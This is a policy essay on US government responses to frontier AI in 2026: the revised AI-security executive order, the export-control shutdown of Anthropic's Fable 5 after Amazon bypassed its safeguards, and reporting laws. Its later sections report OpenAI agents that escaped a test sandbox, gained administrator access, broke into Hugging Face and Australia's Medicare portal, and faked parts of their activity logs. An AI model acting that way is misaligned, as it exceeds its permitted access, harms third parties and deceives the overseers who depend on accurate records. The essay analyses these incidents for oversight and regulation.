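Anthropic briefed senior officials across several agencies before announcing Mythos on April 7, 2026, though it had no federal duty to do so. Just Security argues that the administration discarded a tool for learning about this kind of danger when it revoked Biden's order. The loss probably made little difference with Mythos, because Anthropic volunteered the information, but a more secretive company could have withheld it.

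The White House then drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity that would have extended agreements under which the Commerce Department already tested some companies' models before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on May 20 the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in.

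David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called Trump that morning. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) describes similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models, though Musk reportedly denied involvement. Trump himself said he called off the order because it might weaken America's lead in AI (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

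The objectors feared that a voluntary review would harden into a licensing system, slow American companies down and let China overtake them. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, so any company that took part would release later than one that did not. The reviews might also have overwhelmed the government's testers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies had released six models. At that rate, testers would be reviewing about six models at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. Officials would also have helped to choose the "trusted partners" who got early access, so they could have favoured some firms over others.

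Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that these drawbacks are real but think the order is justified despite them. They warn that without a settled process, the government would improvise after an attack and probably overreact. Others besides the industry's allies think the order could lead to more regulation. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, told corporate clients that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, expects parts of it to appear in government contracts. Further regulation may be an advantage for anyone worried about catastrophe.

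Trump signed a revised order on June 2, without a ceremony. The order bars reading its framework as a licensing requirement. The leaked draft already contained the same sentence, although The Washington Times (2026) presents it as part of a compromise. The important known change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Under Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Much of the press counted the 30 days back from public release, which could come later.

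Review under the order is voluntary, and officials cannot block a release. The order covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a pathogen. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A threshold based on what models can do should remain useful longer than one based on computation. But because the tests are classified, developers have to ask whether their models are covered. The NSA is also part of the department that blacklisted Anthropic, which may make some companies wary of sharing a model and others afraid to refuse.

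The episode looks a lot like capture. People with a stake in the industry reached the President privately, and twelve days later the part of the review that would have delayed companies most had been cut by two-thirds. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had publicly asked for mandatory testing, but they did not get it. Trump may have needed little persuading, though. An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that he "just hates regulation". The industry was also divided, since several executives had been willing to attend the signing. And a shorter review may have been a sensible response to the shortage of testers.

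Nobody had to explain why 30 days was enough to test a frontier model. Outsiders know about the calls only because officials talked to reporters, and they can compare the two versions only because someone leaked the draft. Both versions of New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, are public.

The order came 56 days after the Mythos announcement, which was quick by legislative standards, but it bound no company. The first binding measure was the export-control letter that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic ten days later. The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to design the voluntary framework, which they have still not published. The EU could start enforcing its own rules for such models the day after that deadline.

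## The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline on June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial model that the public was already using.

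The shutdown is the closest thing so far to a direct test of executive discretion over a frontier model. A few officials heard of a danger, judged it in private and acted within about a day. Outsiders can partly check that judgement, because Anthropic later ran the disputed tests on other models and published the results.

### From release to withdrawal

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of one model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has strong safeguards against such use and went on general release. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government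 about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11, night | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, by the company's account |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
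| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 23 | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce lets named organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

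Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 he waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained shut down, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

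The June 30 letter ended the remaining controls in return for Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter gives no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

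### What each side says happened

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side on X on June 13, as Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and hoped to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the flaw.

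Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by any definition. He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, since it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He denied any link to the company's dispute with the Defense Department. Senior White House officials told Politico that the export controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

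Lutnick also wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations and that the company blocks its products in China.

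Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but considers the flaw narrow. Fable 5 had identified several software weaknesses for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the weaknesses the company had reviewed as minor and already known. Anthropic says that officials offered only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specifics.

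Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same weaknesses. All eight models it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. The company argues that nobody can yet make perfect safeguards, and that if the government recalled every model with a flaw like this one, no developer could release anything.

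Other specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's findings. Anthropic had shown her the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for an end to the restrictions.

Both sides say there was a bypass, and neither disputes that Anthropic kept the model online after officials asked the company to withdraw it. They disagree about the warning Anthropic received. An official described hours of talks early on Friday, while Anthropic's source described a call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

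Anthropic has the better public evidence on how serious the flaw was, because the government has released no test results. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and its evidence concerns only one reported technique. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is true, the government's own specialists did not share the alarm of June 12, or no longer did by the end of the month.

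Within about two and a half weeks, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This favours the government, because Anthropic could do much of what officials say they had asked for. However, the filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, a regulation numbered section 744.22, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, send an "is informed" letter when specific exports carry an unacceptable risk of use by military intelligence services in certain countries. The other, a clause of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that clause.

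"Is informed" letters are common in the chip trade. Commerce uses them to stop sales to particular buyers, often before it publishes a wider restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national, including citizens of US allies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented for a rule about countries such as China and Russia, but accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence.

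A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a request to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back, but the model's weights stay on those computers. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology.

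Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is a stretch to call a model's answer a release of the model. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The rules on exports to foreigners inside the country also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source from it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on for the view that remote use of software is not an export.

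Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. It would have had little reason to do so if BIS already had that power. BIS might also have listed model weights as a controlled item under the AI Diffusion Rule if the Commerce Department had not abandoned that rule in May 2025.

Commerce could reply that access now gives away more than it used to, because a foreign developer could use distillation to transfer some of a model's ability to its own model without obtaining the weights. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, and the rules do not treat that possibility as enough.

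*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers Commerce a different argument. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks might qualify. Release would not be in dispute, because the user obviously receives the answer. However, this argument covers only dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

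Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible on its face but uncertain. Controlling the weights alone would be easier to defend legally, but it would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, and Anthropic might need some of those employees to repair the safeguards. A worldwide ban on access looks considerably harder to defend. Commerce was likely to lose in court, though not certain to, because judges give the executive some latitude on security matters.

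### The lawsuit and the missing review

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, the litigation technology start-up Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion has employees in Canada, so a licence requirement for foreigners affected it directly. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority, and that a model and its answers are the kind of informational materials that Congress has protected from some trade controls.

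The controls ended a week after Legion sued, and no ruling on their legality had been reported by early December. Their withdrawal may have left the judge with nothing to decide, but Legion can argue that the case should continue because the government says it has the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Similarly, years of litigation over the AIG rescue produced no binding decision on whether the Fed had acted lawfully.

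Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to approve the letter either. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal agreement. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it followed an evaluation of the risks. He pointed to CAISI as the body that does such evaluations.

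In a June 18 letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked Lutnick whether Commerce followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology to control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler's description of the general practice for "is informed" letters does not explain why Commerce could skip the steps attached to the other provision Lutnick had cited.

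### OpenAI's delay and the unpublished framework

The effects soon spread beyond Anthropic. OpenAI had planned an open launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. By July 8 the administration had cleared a broad launch.

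OpenAI received a request rather than an order under threat of criminal penalties, but it had just seen what could follow a refusal. When asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in Trump's June order.

A White House official said agencies had finished designing that process by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The resulting framework is supposed to set out, among other things, how officials must protect a company's secrets while they have its model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

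The public has not seen the framework. The order does not classify it, and the official explained only that unclassified material is not always something to "broadcast". The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, and on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, such as which models the framework covers and who has access to it. It remained unpublished in early December.

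The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that although no single step creates a licensing system, together they amount to one because they let the President's officials set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. Officials have used similar language. One told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration before release. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

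Strictly speaking, the argument is overstated, because no published law or rule forbids a company to release a frontier model without permission. In practice, though, a company whose model is very good at hacking would be reckless to release it without permission. The arrangement also lacks the features that make ordinary licensing tolerable to applicants, such as written criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The think tank accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos too.

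### Speed, predictability, capture and legitimacy

The government acted very quickly. The letter came less than 24 hours after Amazon's call, and users lost access a few hours later, which is about as fast as the Fed's rescue of AIG. The response looks less impressive when measured from April 7, when Anthropic announced what the first Mythos model could do, 66 days before the letter. Government testers spent some of that time probing Fable 5's safeguards, but no one published a standard for how bad a bypass would have to be to justify a recall.

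The shutdown was about as unpredictable as the 2025 tariffs. Anthropic had released the model with the government's knowledge and, a person close to the company told Reuters, with its approval. Anthropic says it then had less than four and a half hours between the first demand and a binding order. The terms changed twice more in 18 days. Anthropic's customers had no notice, and Spencer Fane warns that most contracts cover short interruptions and permanent losses, while an outage of this length is neither. The Commerce Department has never published the detailed terms that Anthropic accepted.

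The evidence on regulatory capture is mixed. Private calls from companies set off the process. At least five unnamed companies besides Amazon contacted officials, and a rival could gain a lot from a competitor's shutdown. Amazon, however, stood to lose money by raising the alarm because it has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, which makes its warning more believable. A source told Politico that the government had approached Amazon first, asking for feedback on the model. OpenAI's delay two weeks later also counts against the idea that officials were protecting Anthropic's main rival.

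The framework raises a more ordinary concern about industry influence, because three leading developers commented on rules for their own products and the public could not. The rules will affect small developers, security researchers and foreign governments, who will not know what the three companies asked for. Studies of rulemaking would predict industry influence in this situation but could not detect it.

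The suspicion that a grudge was behind the order did more damage to its legitimacy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had blacklisted Anthropic in February, treated the shutdown as proof that he had been right. His reaction is weak evidence of Lutnick's motives, and officials later restrained OpenAI as well. But because the letter was secret and contained no evidence, the administration could not show that it would have treated another company the same way.

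The dispute over exports shows that the government's legal authority was doubtful, and acceptance of the shutdown was mixed. At a hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters, and a Republican colleague questioned BIS's policies. British and French politicians concluded that their countries should not depend on technology that the US government can switch off. In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

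### What risk the shutdown averted

The benefit of withdrawing a model depends on what attackers could do without it. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two tests. Under an incremental-risk test, officials restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do substantially more than other available tools do. Under a capability test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restricting a model, even if other available tools have it too. Anthropic's defence assumes the incremental test. Officials seem to have mixed the two, since they described a dangerous ability but also said no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

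The shutdown's net effect depends heavily on how much damage attackers could have done with other models. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers would have done 100 units of damage using Fable 5 in the 18 days, and 95 units using the next-best public model. The shutdown then averted 5 units. If defenders who lost access to the models would have prevented 8 units, the shutdown increased total damage by 3. If attackers could have done only 40 units of damage with other models, the shutdown would have averted 60, for a net reduction of 52. Anthropic's tests suggest that the true figures are closer to the first case for the behaviour Amazon reported. The tests are not evidence about other behaviour that a wider bypass might have unlocked.

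Hoefer thinks critics undervalue the capability test, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also supports a short hold while testers learn whether a feared harm is real, and testers did learn something during these 18 days. The hold would have been easier to defend if Fable 5's weights had been about to become public. But Anthropic could switch the model off at any moment, so waiting another day to examine Amazon's report would have risked only what attackers could do in that day, though on the government's account they may already have been at work.

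Several kinds of evidence could settle whether this was a false stop:

- The records of use from June 9 to 12 would show whether anyone else had found the bypass and what they did with it. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, so these records existed throughout the shutdown.
- Independent testers could repeat Anthropic's comparison, and try to extend Amazon's technique to more dangerous tasks.
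- The government could give congressional committees, in secret if necessary, its reasons for suspecting a China-linked group.
- A dated record of the calls on June 12 would show whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the flaw first.

Officials also lacked a scale for measuring such flaws. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's description, the bypass Amazon found would score low on the first two. Developers have an interest in low scores, so a government would want its own testers to apply the scale.

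On the public evidence, the shutdown probably averted little immediate harm. Its lasting gains are the new filter and Anthropic's promises of earlier access and faster reporting. Whether those required a shutdown depends on what was said in the disputed phone calls. If Amodei flatly refused to repair the flaw, the order achieved something that a request had not. If officials allowed 90 minutes without explaining the threat, they didn't find out whether a request would have been enough.

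### How much one case can show

This one case shows that the US government can cut off worldwide access to a leading model in an evening, using a statute that Congress wrote for other purposes, much as Posner and Vermeule would have predicted.

One case provides far less evidence about how often officials would be right. Suppose a researcher starts by treating every possible share of such orders that are justified, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. Nobody has established that this order was a mistake. If it clearly was, the researcher's best estimate would fall from 50% to 33%, but the true share could still plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 78%.

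The circumstances were also unusually favourable to a quick order. Anthropic was based in the United States, ran the models on servers it controlled or could cut off, and obeyed within hours. If it had published the weights on June 9, the letter three days later would have come too late. The feared harm was hacking, which other models could reproduce and testers could examine using known software flaws. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would be harder to test safely. The government also learned of the bypass from a large company with access to senior officials, and it cannot count on getting warnings that way.

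The effect on other developers may matter more in the long run than the 18-day shutdown itself. Kessler expects the threat of a letter to lead companies to approach the government before they release a model. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, instead expects developers to tell officials less about their models. In June, OpenAI showed the government a model it wanted to sell, which supports Kessler's view. But a company that discovers a flaw in a model already on the market has much more to lose by reporting it.

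## Government responses to the AI agent incidents of 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department could act within a day because Amazon had called officials about a model already on sale. Officials are much less likely to get such a call about a model that a company is still testing or uses only internally. Federal reviews before release do not cover a model that nobody plans to release, so officials depend on the company to report a dangerous event, unless a victim notices it first.

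Two incidents that summer show how long this can take. Both involved AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Neither incident caused anything close to catastrophic harm, but both were the kind of near miss that regulators most need to hear about.

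### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on two of the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13 to look for material that would help them with a test. They copied four private collections of code. OpenAI was running the test, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the agents got out. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

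Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day. OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it knew about the link, but its staff had seen signs of trouble for eight weeks. The table shows when reports would have been due if a law had required one within 72 hours or 15 days of each finding.

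| What OpenAI staff found | Date | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent exchanging messages with others, and forbidden internet access | About May 26 | May 29 | June 10 |
| Agents probing the research network | June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| Agents with administrator-level control of a shared software service | July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
| Probable link to Hugging Face | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

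Even if California's SB 53 had covered all four findings, its usual 15-day deadline would have required a report on only the May finding before the break-in began. A 72-hour deadline would have required reports on the first three by then.

An early report would have helped only if someone had understood its significance, and OpenAI's own staff did not. On June 27, the employees on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, responders took the compromised service offline, but the company resumed hacking tests two days later. OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages to each other, and it accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

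No outside investigator has published a check of what OpenAI's managers knew in May. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' conduct between June 26 and July 13, working at OpenAI for six days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the three investigators agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well the company had investigated the incident or fixed its causes.

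### Whether the law required a report

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The agents' escape did not count as a reportable loss of control because it had not killed or injured anyone. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

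That exclusion may be narrower than it sounds. A model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if no one is injured, and the California Legislature's text makes an exception only for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, yet Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. However, the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. OpenAI probably did not break its duty to report, but the wording makes it easy for a company to decide that it doesn't have to report.

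Large developers also send the same office confidential summaries of internal risk, but these do not replace an alert, and the public cannot see whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the signs from May. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

How EU law applies is less clear. The duty to report serious incidents was already in force, but the European Commission could not enforce it until twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research and testing on models that have not yet reached the market, which probably exempts the research model. The exclusion is less likely to cover GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was already supplying to customers and whose agents also ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. Even if GPT-5.6 is not exempt, the reporting duty applies only if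 the harm was severe enough to qualify as a serious incident.

If a duty to report did apply, the EU's code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI announced the breach in a blog post within that time, but a blog post is not a report to the AI Office. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions Hugging Face, a software supplier and outside advisers, but no public authority. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, without naming them. These accounts do not make clear whether the AI Office received a report.

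### The Medicare portal

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent intruded into Australia's Medicare portal on June 18 and that OpenAI notified Services Australia, a government agency, on September 10, 84 days later. The agent reached public and non-public files, according to the government's account in Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records.

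The 84 days are counted from the intrusion, not from the day OpenAI discovered it. Most of the delay was a failure to detect the intrusion if OpenAI found it only when reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident, but a failure to report it if staff knew in June. A law with a reporting deadline would shorten only the delay in reporting, because the deadline is normally counted from when the company finds out.

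Australia had no counterpart to SB 53. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* considers how the country's existing criminal and privacy laws might apply to such intrusions. The privacy law's notification duty falls on the organisation that holds people's data, not on the intruder, and applies only when a breach is likely to cause someone serious harm. OpenAI therefore probably had no legal duty to notify Services Australia.

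Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations two weeks after the notice, and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails and text messages, found delays within the government in addition to OpenAI's.

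### What the four governments did

| Government | When it learned | OpenAI's duty to report | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington (Hugging Face) | July 21 at the latest | None specific to unreleased models | Members of Congress demanded records; no known order |
| California (Hugging Face) | July 21 at the latest | None, in the state's view | Hearing on August 10; subpoena about September 30; lawsuit on November 16 |
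| European Union (Hugging Face) | July 21 at the latest | Arguable for GPT-5.6 | Investigation under way by October |
| Australia (Medicare) | September 10 | None apparent | Complaint to OpenAI; public disclosure two weeks later |

None of the four is known to have imposed a binding limit on OpenAI's tests, even though OpenAI's agents had hacked a company. In June, by contrast, the federal government had shut down two Anthropic models over a flaw that might have helped hackers. An export-control letter would have been poorly suited to OpenAI's case, though, because it could have kept the company's foreign employees away from the research model's weights but could not have stopped American employees from running the same test.

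An order would also have had less to stop, because OpenAI began shutting down the test on July 20 and had halted all training and use of the research model by July 25. An order could still have set conditions for restarting. In August, the attorneys general of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter requesting similar conditions, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). The letter asked, but did not order, OpenAI to preserve its records and stop all such tests until it could show that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way". Alabama followed the letter with a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced on August 24.

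### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had some leverage over OpenAI through a binding agreement he signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes him saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". But he did not serve the subpoena announced in his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) until about September 30. He sued on November 16, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement.

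*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports two legal grounds for the suit. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the community at large. Both are older and broader than SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, while assuring the public that its safeguards were strong. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and says OpenAI ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Findings from May to July in OpenAI's own report give this claim some support, but they do not show that managers understood the danger.

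The complaint also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company responded to subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even an official with subpoena power could not get a full account four months after the event.

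Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. An order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

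OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaving agents, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Its competitors may have avoided similar suits partly because they have disclosed so little. Publishing failures gives prosecutors evidence, so the suit could discourage the openness that officials currently depend on. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claims.

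### Slow orders or late notice

Faster decisions alone would not have been enough in the Medicare breach. Suppose an Australian official had the power to order OpenAI to stop such tests, and would normally have taken 30 days to decide. Deciding in one day would have saved 29 days, while cutting the wait for notice from 84 days to three would have saved 81. Officials cannot use an emergency power until they learn of the emergency, and a law can require companies to report it before officials have any reason to ask.

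However, existing laws did not produce timely notice either. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the agents broke into Hugging Face, and the state itself read it as requiring nothing. Mission Local notes that the law also did not cover unauthorized access by Anthropic's and Meta's systems, or a May incident in which OpenAI agents reportedly hijacked a German website. The public learned about the break-in because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI chose to explain it.

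A clear legal duty to report does not guarantee prompt reports. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency, which OpenAI had been so late to notify, reported 117 of them (71%) 50 or more days after becoming aware of them.

Reporting laws are still defensible after this evidence, but only if they cover more near misses than SB 53, which failed because it left out too many. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. That bill set a 72-hour deadline for reports and covered models acting on their own, if this demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophic harm. It might have prompted a report after July 5, but OpenAI could have argued that an agent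 meddling with a test server posed no such risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, thinks the mandatory audits in SB 1047 would have helped. Auditors might have recognised what OpenAI's staff missed, if they had looked in the right weeks.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws and argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A broader reporting duty would bring in more false alarms, so the office receiving the reports would need staff who could tell a harmless software fault from an agent escaping its test. A legislature could reduce the burden by asking for a short notice within 72 hours and a full account later.

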